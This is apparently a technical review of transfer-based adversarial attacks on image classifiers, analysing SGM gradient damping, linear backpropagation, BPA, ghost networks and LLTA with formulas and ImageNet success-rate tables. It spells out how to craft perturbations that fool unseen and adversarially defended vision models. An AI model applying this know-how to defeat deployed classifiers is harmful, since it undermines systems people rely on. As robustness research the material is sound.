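In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet validation images with ε = 16 and ten steps of size 2, and repeated each attack five times with different random seeds. They used γ = 0.2 for ResNet surrogates and γ = 0.5 for DenseNets. For comparison, they ran ordinary PGD, MI-FGSM and the diverse-input attack (DI), which computes each gradient on a randomly resized or padded copy of the image. The table shows percentage success rates for their best ResNet and best DenseNet surrogate. SENet-154 is a residual network that also reweights its channels for each image.

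| Surrogate and attack | Surrogate itself | VGG19 | SENet-154 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, PGD | 99.91 | 45.03 | 29.35 | 26.56 | 19.10 |
| ResNet-152, MI-FGSM | 99.77 | 65.42 | 53.07 | 50.22 | 41.71 |
| ResNet-152, DI | 99.90 | 74.01 | 57.49 | 53.95 | 43.47 |
| ResNet-152, PGD with SGM | 99.87 | 79.90 | 61.83 | 57.22 | 45.44 |
| DenseNet-201, PGD | 99.89 | 57.61 | 39.78 | 36.01 | 25.92 |
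| DenseNet-201, MI-FGSM | 99.84 | 75.09 | 64.38 | 59.62 | 50.05 |
| DenseNet-201, DI | 99.81 | 78.11 | 61.75 | 60.04 | 49.00 |
| DenseNet-201, PGD with SGM | 99.67 | 82.66 | 72.03 | 65.48 | 54.97 |

Damping raised PGD's success rate by 25 to 35 percentage points in all eight pairings of a surrogate with a different target, and the attack still fooled the surrogate almost every time. SGM's lead over the better rival attacks was much smaller. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, SGM beat DI by 5.9 points on VGG19 and by 1.4 points on Inception-v4.

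Wu and colleagues selected images that all the surrogates classified correctly but did not require the same of the targets, so some of the counted successes may be images that a target misclassifies even without an attack. This inflates every attack's success rate but cannot explain the gap between PGD and SGM. The five runs repeat the attack on the same trained networks, so their standard deviations, mostly below one point, do not measure how much the rates would vary if someone retrained ResNet-152.

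The baseline, at least, looks sound. PGD attacks crafted on ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 26.56% of the time, close to the 26.7% that Dong and colleagues had found for I-FGSM with a somewhat different 152-layer network and larger images.

Perturbation size cannot be the main reason for SGM's success, because MI-FGSM made much larger perturbations that transferred less well. The root-mean-square change was 6.29 pixel steps for PGD, 7.71 for SGM and 12.55 for MI-FGSM. The budget caps the change at each pixel, but an attack whose steps keep reversing each other leaves many pixels well short of the cap. SGM changed pixels more than PGD did, which suggests that its successive steps agreed more often.

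The benefit also depends on taking many steps. With a single step from ResNet-152, damping raised the success rate against VGG19 from 41.96% to 47.54%, a gain of about 6 points, compared with 35 for ten steps. (The comparison is not exact because the one-step attack used milder damping, γ = 0.5.) Without damping, the nine additional steps raised the success rate by only about 3 points. This fits Dong and colleagues' explanation that I-FGSM transfers poorly because repeated steps overfit the surrogate. Damping would then help by removing the part of the gradient to which the attack overfits.

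Because SGM changes only the backward pass, an attacker can combine it with methods that change the input or the update. With DenseNet-201 as the source model, adding SGM to MI-FGSM raised the success rates against other networks by 12 to 22 percentage points. MI-FGSM and DI together reached a success rate of 71.05% against Inception-ResNet-v2, and adding SGM raised it to 80.50%.

Attacks also succeeded more often when Wu and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 at once. In this setting, SGM alone had no clear advantage over DI. Against Inception-v4 it was slightly worse (82.97% against 85.04%), but combining SGM with DI raised the success rate to 89.56%. SGM may have gained less on its own here because using several surrogates already discourages overfitting to one network, as damping does.

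Wang and colleagues later combined SGM with more than 30 attacks, using γ = 0.6 in every case. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SGM raised the success rate of PGD against SENet-154 from 17.76% to 37.86%. It also raised the rate of a much stronger attack, which transforms different blocks of the image in different ways, from 57.24% to 72.44%. For a targeted attack with 300 steps, the rate rose from 47.28% to 65.92%. Damping therefore still helps after several years of improvements to the other parts of the attack.

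### The released code

The formula applies one factor of γ to each branch. Wu and colleagues explain in their notes on the released code that the code changes the gradients at the ReLUs because the shortcuts contain none.

This matches the formula only for some blocks. A two-layer branch, as in ResNet-18, has one ReLU inside it, so multiplying the gradient by $\gamma$ there gives the right factor. A bottleneck branch has two, so the same rule would weight the branch by $\gamma^2$, and the code would have to use $\sqrt\gamma$ at each ReLU to match the formula. The ReLU after the addition in an ordinary ResNet lies on every path, so a factor there scales the whole gradient and the sign step discards it.

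Rerunning the code gave success rates against VGG19 of 81.04% with ResNet-152 as the source model and 82.58% with DenseNet-201, close to the published 79.90% and 82.66%. These results don't show that the code applies exactly one factor of γ per branch, so anyone who implements the attack from the formula should check this before comparing values of γ.

### Choosing γ

Wu and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.1 to 1. With ResNet surrogates, the attacks transferred better as γ fell, down to 0.2. With DenseNets, the improvement stopped at about 0.5, and stronger damping made the attacks worse.

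A DenseNet concatenates its layers' outputs instead of adding them. If a layer outputs $z$ together with $f(z)$, its Jacobian is $I$ stacked on $J$, and SGM replaces $J$ with $\gamma J$, so a path through $k$ layers still has weight $\gamma^k$.

Wu and colleagues suggest that ResNets need stronger damping to bring out the more transferable information in their shortcuts, but that too much damping discards all the high-level information about the image's class. A difference in depth can hardly explain why the best γ is 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets. The same γ damps a gradient more when it crosses more layers, but DenseNet-121 has 58 layers with shortcuts, only slightly more than the 50 blocks in ResNet-152.

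The experiments suggest that an attacker without access to the target can tune γ on another network, because the best value depended on the surrogate and was about the same for every target. For example, someone who wants to attack SENet-154 from DenseNet-201 can tune γ on VGG19, find that 0.5 works best, and use that. Wu and colleagues tuned γ on three of the networks they later used as targets, which would normally make the main results look better than they should, but other targets would have led them to the same choice.

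The value of 0.6 in the later article is a compromise across many architectures. For ResNet-50 alone, Wang and colleagues again found the best value near 0.2, so their results probably understate how well SGM can work with this surrogate.

### One-step attacks on the surrogate itself

Damping can help even when the surrogate is also the target. With ε = 16, it raised the white-box success rate of FGSM from 71.53% to 76.90% on ResNet-152 and from 81.51% to 87.73% on DenseNet-201.

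If the loss were linear, no step within the budget could outperform FGSM, yet SGM moves some pixels in the opposite direction from FGSM. SGM can do better only because the loss is nonlinear and the ordinary gradient becomes a poor guide as the image moves away from its starting point.

The results at different budgets support this. Wu and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 64 and found that SGM beat FGSM except when ε was below 2, where the linear approximation is good. Its advantage was largest for ε between 4 and 16, where FGSM's success rate fell as the budget grew, a clear sign that the step was overshooting. FGSM also did worse on the deeper networks in each family.

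Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage to low-level information in the gradient that passes through the shortcuts. Balduzzi and colleagues' experiments on gradient shattering suggest a related reason. A short path has fewer ReLU thresholds to cross, so its contribution to the gradient may change less between the original image and the edge of the perturbation budget. Neither team tested this on damped gradients. The gain matters little in practice to a white-box attacker, who can take ten steps of PGD and succeed almost every time.

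### Adversarially trained targets

SGM is less effective against targets that have had some form of adversarial training. Wu and colleagues attacked three Inception networks defended by ensemble adversarial training, a method designed to counter transfer attacks in which a model learns from adversarial examples computed on several other networks. They used 20 steps and added the translation-invariant attack (TI), which smooths the gradient as if averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the image. The rates below, in percent, are for an Inception-v3 target trained with adversarial examples from three networks.

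| Attack | From ResNet-152 | From DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.47 | 18.16 |
| MI-FGSM | 24.20 | 31.79 |
| DI | 28.48 | 34.84 |
| PGD with SGM | 31.57 | 41.45 |
| TI | 45.36 | 42.76 |
| TI with SGM | 52.62 | 46.11 |

SGM still more than doubled the success rate of PGD, but TI did better. Against ordinary targets, SGM did better than TI. For attacks transferred from ResNet-152 to VGG19, SGM's success rate was 79.90% and TI's was 54.59%. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, so they seem to correct different faults in the gradient.

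Damping achieved very little against models trained on their own adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues tested three such defences and found that SGM added between 0.5 and 2.2 points to the success rate of PGD. Against one of them, the rate rose from 21.25% to 22.40%, and part of that 21% may be ordinary mistakes on unaltered images. The rate rose much more, from 11.78% to 29.53%, against a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it. Making perturbations less specific to the surrogate evidently does not help much when the target has become insensitive to most small perturbations.

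### Why the short paths might transfer better

Wu and colleagues believe that shortcuts expose low-level information, such as edges and textures, that different networks share. The long paths would then carry features specific to each network. This is plausible, but their transfer rates do not test it directly, because they show that damping helps but not what the damped gradient contains.

Wang and colleagues looked at the gradient with SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image to show which regions influence the answer. In DenseNet-121, the highlighted regions spread from small details to larger parts of the image as γ fell from 1 to 0.5. ResNet-50, the target, also became less sure of the correct class. Its confidence fell from 41.35% to almost zero for one image and from 19.71% to 5.50% for another. But they examined only four images, all of which the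 networks had classified with high confidence, so this illustrates the idea better than it supports it. (The article also has a theoretical account, which relates the damped gradient to the distribution of natural images.)

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* compares damping to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It concludes that SGM produces perturbations with smaller interactions, meaning the effect of changing one part of the image depends less on changes elsewhere.

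The comparison is more exact than it may seem. Suppose that an attacker keeps the gradient through each branch with probability γ, independently of the others, and otherwise sets it to zero. Since the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L}\prod_{i=L}^{1}(I+b_iJ_i)\right] = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L}\prod_{i=L}^{1}(I+\gamma J_i),$$

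where each $b_i$ is 1 with probability γ and 0 otherwise. SGM thus computes, in one pass, the average over all the ways of closing some of the branches. With γ = 0.2 and 16 blocks, an average of about 13 branches are closed at a time. That makes SGM resemble an attack on many shallow routes through the surrogate, although all of them share the activations of the full network. The step from there to smaller interactions is an argument by analogy, because averaging the gradient does not by itself determine how the changed pixels act together.

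### Do more shortcuts make attacks transfer better?

Wu and colleagues also claim that the more skip connections a network has, the better its adversarial examples transfer, and they question the habit of using skip connections to build ever deeper networks. As evidence, they tested eight surrogates against one target, Inception-v3, using γ = 0.5 for every surrogate. The second column gives the number of residual blocks for the ResNets and densely connected layers for the DenseNets, and the rates are in percent.

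| Surrogate | Blocks or dense layers | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.23 | 28.92 |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.38 | 43.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.80 | 36.71 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 22.98 | 38.38 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.56 | 44.84 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58 | 30.71 | 57.38 |
| DenseNet-169 | 82 | 30.90 | 60.45 |
| DenseNet-201 | 98 | 36.01 | 65.48 |

The claim holds within each family, where deeper networks are better surrogates. Wu and colleagues treat ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 as one family because their branches have two layers, the three bottleneck ResNets as a second, and the DenseNets as a third.

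More shortcuts do not consistently give better results across families. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have the same number of shortcuts, yet with damping ResNet-34 reaches 43.43% and ResNet-50 reaches 36.71%. ResNet-34 also scores higher than ResNet-101, which has twice as many shortcuts, and comes within 1.5 points of ResNet-152, which has three times as many. The type of branch apparently matters at least as much as the number of shortcuts.

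The PGD results support the claim even less. Without damping, the five ResNets range only from 22.80% to 26.56%, although the largest has six times as many shortcuts as the smallest. Against VGG19, ordinary attacks did worse as the ResNet surrogate became more complex. Wu and colleagues suspect that a shallow surrogate resembles a shallow target more closely than a deep one does. If so, how well an attack transfers depends on both the surrogate and the target, so the number of shortcuts in the surrogate is not enough to predict it.

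DenseNets look like better surrogates, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to their many skip connections, with DenseNet-201 having about 30 times as many as ResNet-152. But part of the gap comes from setting γ to 0.5, which suits DenseNets and is too mild for ResNets. With γ = 0.2, ResNet-152 reaches 57.22% against Inception-v3, which narrows its gap with DenseNet-201 from about 21 points to 8. The two networks also differ in many other ways, including how they combine features and how many layers they have.

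Depth also confounds the comparisons within families. ResNet-152 has more blocks than ResNet-50, so it has more shortcuts but also more layers and parameters. Separating these effects would require comparing networks of the same depth with and without shortcuts, but all eight surrogates have shortcuts.

### A security weakness?

Wu and colleagues showed that, in a network with skip connections, an attacker who favours the gradient through them gets adversarial examples that fool other networks more often. They call this a "security weakness" of skip connections, but their result does not show that the network would have been a worse surrogate without them.

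Later results further weaken the link to shortcuts. Wang and colleagues obtained similar gains from Inception-v3, which has no skip connections but does have parallel paths of different lengths. They therefore refer to generalized "skip connections", and they describe the effect in their abstract as an "interesting property" rather than a security weakness, as in the original paper. If damping the longer paths helps even without an identity shortcut, the shortcut may be only the most convenient example of a short path.

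It is also unclear whose security the shortcuts weaken, because SGM exploits the surrogate, which the attacker chooses and runs privately. A company that removed the shortcuts from its own model would not stop anyone from computing perturbations on a public ResNet-152. These experiments give no sign that networks without shortcuts are harder targets. VGG19 has no shortcuts, yet SGM perturbations from ResNet-152 fooled it more often than they fooled SENet-154 or Inception-ResNet-v2, which both have them.

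## Linear backpropagation: changing the gradient at the activation functions

Damping shrinks the gradient from a residual branch but keeps its direction. An attacker can also change the direction by altering how the gradient passes back through the activation functions inside the branch. A ReLU's derivative is 0 where its input is negative, so an inactive unit passes no gradient back, even if a moderate change to the image would activate it.

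*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) proposed linear backpropagation (LinBP), an attack that ignores these zeros. LinBP runs the forward pass as usual, but in the backward pass it treats the ReLUs from a chosen layer onwards as the identity function.

### From a linear network to a linear backward pass

LinBP grew out of a suggestion by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer because neural networks resemble linear models trained on the same data. If so, examples made on a more linear surrogate should transfer better. Guo and colleagues removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 and used it to attack other networks with I-FGSM, with ε = 0.03 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The success rate against a wide residual network rose from 64.32% to 76.70%, although the change made the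 surrogate less accurate. Retraining the altered network for a while raised the rate to 91.36%, but further training lowered it.

LinBP keeps the original network's accurate forward pass and makes only the backward pass linear. It reached 91.60% without any retraining.

### The rescaling factor

Take a residual block that returns $z + W_2^\top\sigma(W_1^\top z)$, where σ is the ReLU. The Jacobian of its branch is $W_2^\top M W_1^\top$. Here $M$ is a diagonal matrix, or mask, with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. LinBP drops $M$ and multiplies the result by a factor α, so the derivative of the block becomes

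$$I + \alpha\, W_2^\top W_1^\top, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|W_2^\top M W_1^\top\|_2}{\|W_2^\top W_1^\top\|_2}.$$

Without α, the branch's gradient would usually grow relative to the shortcut's, because more hidden units would contribute to it. With random weights and a fraction $p$ of the units active, α would be roughly $\sqrt p$, so if only a tenth of the units were active, dropping $M$ without rescaling would make the branch's gradient about three times larger. Guo and colleagues wanted to prevent this because Wu and colleagues had found that attacks transfer better when more of the gradient flows through the shortcuts. If every unit is active, $M$ is the identity matrix, α is 1 and LinBP gives the ordinary gradient.

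A block with two features and two hidden units shows the effect. Both units add their output to the second feature, so the block returns

$$\big(z_1,\;\; z_2 + \sigma(0.5z_2) + \sigma(-0.6z_1+0.3z_2)\big).$$

At $z = (1, 1)$ the first unit receives 0.5 and is active, while the second receives −0.3 and is inactive. Suppose the gradient arriving from the later layers is $(0.2,\ 1)$.

| Backward pass | Gradient from the branch | Gradient of the whole block |
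|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0.5) | (0.2, 1.5) |
| ReLUs linear, no rescaling | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.4, 1.8) |
| LinBP, α = 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) | (−0.1, 1.4) |

Dropping the mask increases the length of the branch's gradient from 0.5 to 1, and α brings it back to 0.5. The gradient still points in a different direction than before, and the derivative for $z_1$ is now negative.

In this network, the new sign is wrong for small changes to $z_1$, because lowering $z_1$ reduces the loss until $z_1$ reaches 0.5 and the second unit switches on. But in a target with the same weights whose second unit is already active, lowering $z_1$ raises the loss immediately. LinBP thus gives a somewhat less accurate gradient for the surrogate, but one that depends less on which of the surrogate's units are active.

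Masks differ between networks in ways that hurt transfer. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues ran I-FGSM on one network from each of ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. The attacks transferred much better when they replaced the masks in that network's later layers with the target's. Replacing the derivative of the loss with respect to the output scores also helped, and in the first few steps it helped more than replacing the masks. An attacker without access to the target could do neither. They interpret LinBP as addressing the mismatch in the masks but not the mismatch in the scores.

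### Results on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and applied LinBP to the last eight of its sixteen blocks. They ran 300 steps of I-FGSM on 5,000 images that every target classified correctly. For SGM, they tried nine values of γ and reported the best. They also compared LinBP with the intermediate-level attack (ILA), which starts from a finished adversarial example and enlarges the change it causes in a hidden layer. The table gives success rates in percent for ε = 0.05, or about 13/255.

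| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet | MobileNet-v2 | PNASNet | SENet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.78 | 51.34 | 54.92 | 25.26 | 33.90 | 38.64 |
| SGM | 35.26 | 62.96 | 74.14 | 37.58 | 50.64 | 52.12 |
| ILA | 51.62 | 79.66 | 82.20 | 56.14 | 69.18 | 67.76 |
| LinBP | 61.02 | 89.18 | 88.70 | 62.66 | 76.08 | 75.53 |

LinBP almost doubled the average success rate of I-FGSM, and at ε = 0.03 it raised the rate from 22.18% to 46.24%. Part of this gain is due to I-FGSM being a weak baseline. A version of PGD that adds random noise at every step reached 49.98% at ε = 0.05 without LinBP and 82.27% with it.

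With a single step, LinBP raised the average only from 36.09% to 39.45%. Like damping, LinBP apparently helps most by keeping a long attack from overfitting the surrogate. SGM lowered the one-step average to 33.05%, whereas Wu and colleagues had found a small improvement with a deeper ResNet.

LinBP also works when the surrogate has no identity shortcuts. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, it raised PGD's average success rate from 44.11% to 87.32%.

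Adversarially trained targets were much harder to fool. At ε = 0.05, LinBP succeeded 31.32% of the time against an Inception network defended by ensemble adversarial training, while ILA succeeded 25.56% of the time. A ResNet trained on PGD examples misclassified 39.92% of the LinBP images, though the attack may not have caused all of these errors. The ResNet's error rate was already 37.10% at ε = 0.03, so raising ε to 0.05 helped the attack very little.

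### Where to start the linear pass

If LinBP treated every ReLU in a plain network as linear, the gradient would be the product of all the weight matrices and the derivative of the loss at the output. The image would affect this gradient only through the output scores. Keeping the ordinary ReLU derivatives in the early layers preserves information about which features the image activates.

Guo and colleagues found that the starting layer matters, and they used the last eight blocks of ResNet-50 by default. Li and colleagues also varied the starting layer and found that LinBP performed far worse than their own attack when LinBP started in the early layers.

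Most of the benefit seems to come from changing the gradient near the end of the network. In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) tested a related attack that uses a smoother derivative, and varied the layer at which the change starts. Changing only the last ReLU layer of ResNet-50 improved transfer considerably. Including earlier layers helped further at first, but adding still more made little difference for most targets and slightly lowered the success rate against PNASNet.

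### White-box and targeted attacks

LinBP can improve a one-step attack on the surrogate itself. With ε = 0.03, it raised the white-box success rate of FGSM on the CIFAR-10 VGG-19 from 66.68% to 92.50%. Guo and colleagues relate this to a technique for attacking defences that rely on gradient masking. In that technique, the attacker replaces a component that has unhelpful gradients with a smoother substitute during the backward pass.

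There is a theoretical argument that the linear direction can be better even in a white-box attack. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of $d$ ReLUs and random Gaussian weights. The attacker starts at $x$ and tries to match the network's output at an ideal adversarial example $x^\star$. With Θ as the angle between $x$ and $x^\star$, the expected gradients are

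$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \frac d2(x-x^\star) + \frac{d}{2\pi}\Big(\Theta x^\star - \frac{\|x^\star\|}{\|x\|}\sin\Theta\; x\Big), \qquad \text{LinBP:}\quad \frac d2(x-x^\star).$$

A step against the LinBP gradient therefore points, on average, straight at $x^\star$. The ordinary gradient has a second term that makes the step deviate from this direction. For small enough steps, the theorem guarantees that LinBP ends up at least as close to $x^\star$ on average as the ordinary gradient does. But the theorem assumes random weights, and training gives the weights a structure that could change the result. It also concerns attacks on the network that supplies the gradients, so it does not explain why attacks transfer to other networks.

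LinBP can weaken targeted attacks. With Inception-v3 as both surrogate and target and ε = 16/255, ordinary PGD produced the chosen wrong class 99.98% of the time, but PGD with LinBP did so only 4.26% of the time. The altered gradient still led away from the correct class, but no longer reliably towards the chosen one. This effect depends on the surrogate. When ResNet-50 was both surrogate and target, PGD with LinBP succeeded 99.16% of the time. Targeted attacks from ResNet-50 also transferred slightly better with LinBP, succeeding 6.74% of the time on average instead of 0.23%.

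Such failures are possible because LinBP's forward and backward passes correspond to two different functions, as *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* points out. So, as with SGM, nothing guarantees that a step raises the surrogate's loss. The same paper proves that LinBP produces perturbations with smaller interactions than an ordinary multi-step attack does, but the proof covers a simplified version of the attack that omits the sign and clipping operations and takes infinitely many tiny steps.

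### The Backward Propagation Attack

Wang and colleagues argue that any layer that cuts off the gradient, including max-pooling, harms transfer. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest value in each small window of its input. The gradient passes back only to that value's position, so in a window of four, the other three positions receive no gradient.

The first test of this, on ResNet-50, removed more of the gradient. Setting a random half of it to zero between two stages of the network lowered the success rate against a DenseNet only from 51.26% to 49.52%. With 90% removed, the rate was still 39.82%. This is weak support for the argument, because an attack can evidently lose a lot of gradient at random without much harm.

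Restoring the missing gradient had a clearer effect. Replacing a random half of the zeros in the ReLU derivatives with ones raised the rate to 60.74%, but replacing all of them gave no further gain (60.44%). For max-pooling, replacing 30% of the zeros raised the rate from 51.30% with the ordinary backward pass to 57.16%, but replacing all of them lowered it to 48.34%.

Their Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) therefore restores the gradient selectively. At a ReLU it uses the derivative of SiLU, a smooth activation function that multiplies its input $u$ by the sigmoid $s(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$:

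$$\operatorname{SiLU}'(u) = s(u)\,\big(1 + u\,(1-s(u))\big).$$

This derivative is 0.93 at $u = 1$, 0.5 at 0 and 0.07 at −1, and it is slightly negative below about −1.3. BPA therefore restores the gradient mainly for units just below their threshold, the ones that a small change to the image is most likely to switch on.

In the two-unit example, the active unit gets a weight of 0.74 and the inactive one 0.35. The branch then contributes (−0.21, 0.48), which has length 0.52. This is close to the ordinary 0.5, although the SiLU rule has no counterpart of α.

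At a max-pooling layer, BPA divides the gradient among all the positions in the window. A position with value $v_i$ gets the share

$$\frac{e^{t v_i}}{\sum_j e^{t v_j}},$$

where $t$ controls how strongly the largest value dominates. With $t = 10$, the setting for ResNet-50, a window with the values 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 gives 73% of the gradient to the first position, 27% to the second and almost nothing to the others. Equal shares ($t = 0$) worked worst of the settings tested, though BPA with equal shares still transferred better than ordinary MI-FGSM.

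An ablation with ResNet-50 as the surrogate separates the effects of the two changes. The attacks used ten steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives average success rates in percent over nine target models, three of them defended by ensemble adversarial training.

| Change to the backward pass | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 26.9 |
| Max-pooling only | 21.7 | 34.4 |
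| ReLU only | 31.0 | 40.1 |
| Both (BPA) | 37.1 | 47.0 |

Most of BPA's lead over LinBP comes from changing the derivative of max-pooling. ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, but changing its derivative alone added 4 points to PGD and almost 8 to MI-FGSM. In the same setting, LinBP averaged 29.3% with PGD, and replacing its constant derivative of 1 with the SiLU derivative added less than 2 points.

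Max-pooling may also explain the results for VGG-19, which has five max-pooling layers. With an ImageNet VGG-19 as the surrogate, LinBP raised PGD's average success rate only from 14.1% to 15.0%, while BPA raised it to 29.3%. LinBP had worked well with a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, so this small gain suggests that the benefit of treating ReLUs as linear in the backward pass varies considerably with the surrogate and the dataset.

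Wang and colleagues attribute BPA's success to a closer relation between the gradient and the loss. They measured how much the surrogate's loss rises after a small step along the gradient, divided by the step size. The average was 240.51 for BPA and 149.23 for ordinary backpropagation. But the distance moved is also proportional to the length of the gradient, so a method that makes the gradient longer can score higher without finding a better direction. Among very small steps of the same length, none raises the loss more than a step along the true gradient.

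### Restoring the branch and damping it

SGM and LinBP change different properties of the branch's gradient. SGM only shrinks it, making the block's derivative $I+\gamma J$. LinBP restores the part that the ReLUs cut off and uses $\alpha$ to keep the gradient at its ordinary size, making the derivative $I+\alpha\bar J$, where $\bar J$ is the branch's Jacobian without the ReLU mask. An attacker can do both by using $I+\gamma\alpha\bar J$.

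Guo and colleagues tried this combination, and Wang and colleagues combined SGM with BPA. The table gives average success rates in percent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and γ = 0.5 in the combined attacks.

| Method and budget | Ordinary gradient | SGM alone | LinBP or BPA alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinBP, ε = 0.03 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 46.2 | 52.0 |
| LinBP, ε = 0.05 | 38.6 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 78.9 |
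| BPA, ε = 8/255 | 17.6 | 26.3 | 37.1 | 44.5 |

The gains from SGM and BPA nearly add up, at 8.7 and 19.5 points separately and 26.9 together. SGM helps less when combined with LinBP than it does alone, especially at the larger budget, where LinBP already fools some targets almost 90% of the time and leaves little room for improvement. Guo and colleagues also damped only the eight blocks that LinBP changes, which may have limited the gain.

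The best amount of damping also seems to change. With LinBP, γ = 0.5 worked better than γ = 0.3 at every budget, whereas Wu and colleagues found 0.2 best for ResNets. There may be less reason to suppress the branches, since α already keeps them from growing and their direction is less specific to the surrogate.

Which method works better on its own depends on the target. In the paper on perturbation decay, Li and colleagues tested both on 13 targets, using ResNet-50 as the source model and a budget of 8/255. Average success rates were almost equal, at 41.15% for LinBP and 40.59% for SGM. LinBP did better against all seven older convolutional networks, including a DenseNet (81.56% against 73.28%). SGM did better against the other six targets, which were four vision transformers, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and a network built from fully connected layers. However, both methods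 had low success rates on these six, never exceeding 23%.

Their own attack did better than both, with an average of 57.06%. It keeps the ordinary ReLU derivative but computes the later layers' gradient at hidden features much closer to those of the original image. These features retain as little as a tenth of the change the perturbation caused. The masks and predictions then match those of the target network more closely, so an attacker can reduce the mismatch between networks without making the backward pass linear.

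The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack, described in the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, replaces ReLU with the smooth function SoftPlus and also scales down the residual branches. In the survey's benchmark, BPA still outperforms LinBP by a wide margin, but BPA's rules apply only to surrogates with ReLUs or max-pooling. Vision transformers generally have neither, and most of the attacks the survey lists for them change the gradient at the attention layers or for individual image patches.

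## Random, learned and fitted weights on the residual branches

SGM uses the same damping factor for every branch, every image and every step of the attack. Ghost Networks, an attack from 2018, draws the branch weights at random. Learning to Learn Transferable Attack (LLTA) searches for new weights at each step. The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) fits them to a measure of how directly an attack moves images away from natural data. That measure later became the basis of a theoretical explanation of SGM.

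### Ghost networks

Attacks computed on several surrogates at once usually transfer better, but training the surrogates is expensive. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, make many variants of a single trained network by multiplying each shortcut by a random number close to 1:

$$z_i = \lambda_i z_{i-1} + f_i(z_{i-1}), \qquad \lambda_i \sim U[1-\Lambda,\ 1+\Lambda].$$

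Each draw of the random numbers $\lambda_i$ gives a "ghost network", which needs no training or storage. The numbers change the forward pass, so each ghost network has its own activations and predictions. Its gradient is the true gradient of its own loss, unlike the direction that SGM computes.

The derivative of a block is now $\lambda_i I + J_i = \lambda_i(I + J_i/\lambda_i)$, so multiplying the shortcut by $\lambda_i$ amounts to weighting the branch by $1/\lambda_i$. For ResNet-50, Λ is 0.22 and the branch weights lie between 0.82 and 1.28, far from SGM's 0.2. They also don't favour the shortcuts on average. If the activations and the gradient at the output stayed fixed, each factor would average $I+J_i$, and the average over all ghosts would be the ordinary gradient. Any improvement in transfer must therefore come from the differences between ghosts or from their altered activations.

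Li and colleagues chose Λ for each network so that its accuracy fell by about 10%. This gave 0.22 for ResNet-50, 0.16 for ResNet-101 and 0.12 for ResNet-152. Deeper networks need a smaller Λ because the random factors multiply along the shortcuts. At these values, the product of all the factors typically varies 1.6- to 1.7-fold up or down in all three networks. In Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, which have no identity shortcuts, the attack instead switches off about 1% of the units at random throughout the network.

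An ordinary ensemble attack computes the gradients of all its surrogates at each step. Li and colleagues avoid most of this computation by attacking a new ghost at each step, so ten steps use ten ghosts and need about as much computation as ten steps on one network. They tested the attack with ε = 8/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images that all nine networks in the experiment classified correctly. The table gives the average success rates, in percent, of attacks from ResNet-50 on the other networks.

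| Surrogates | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | 16.3 | 29.4 | 1 |
| One ghost, kept for all steps | 8.4 | 17.4 | 1 |
| A new ghost at each step | 23.4 | 39.4 | 1 |
| The same ten ghosts at each step | 28.8 | 44.5 | 10 |
| Ten new ghosts at each step | 35.9 | 50.6 | 10 |

A single ghost network was a much worse surrogate than the original network, but ten ghost networks together were better than the original, even when the attack used the same ten at every step. Switching to a new ghost network at each step improved transfer for all six surrogates, although with I-FGSM on Inception-v3 the transfer rate rose only from 5.3% to 6.3%.

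Ghosts also compare well with separately trained networks, mainly because an attack can use so many of them. Over all nine networks, including the surrogate, MI-FGSM's success rate averaged 37.2% using one ResNet-50 and 46.8% using three independently trained ones. Three fixed ghosts of one network gave no improvement (37.2%), but three new ghosts at each step, 30 in total, reached 52.5% with the same amount of computation as the three trained networks.

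The method also improved the winning attack of a 2017 competition on adversarial examples. That attack already used eight surrogates, and its average success rate against the three best defences rose from 33.57% to 39.59%.

### Learned damping factors

Fang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, return to the backward pass. They give each residual layer its own damping factor, so the gradient becomes

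$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L}\,(I+\gamma_L J_L)\cdots(I+\gamma_1 J_1)\,\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

At each step of the attack, LLTA starts with all factors at 0.5 and uses a random search to find values that make this gradient small. It then adds separate random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 to the factors to produce 30 variants, and randomly resizes or pads the image. The last stage uses an idea from meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well to new tasks. LLTA takes a trial step using some of the variants, computes the gradients of other variants at the resulting image, and bases the actual step on both sets of gradients.

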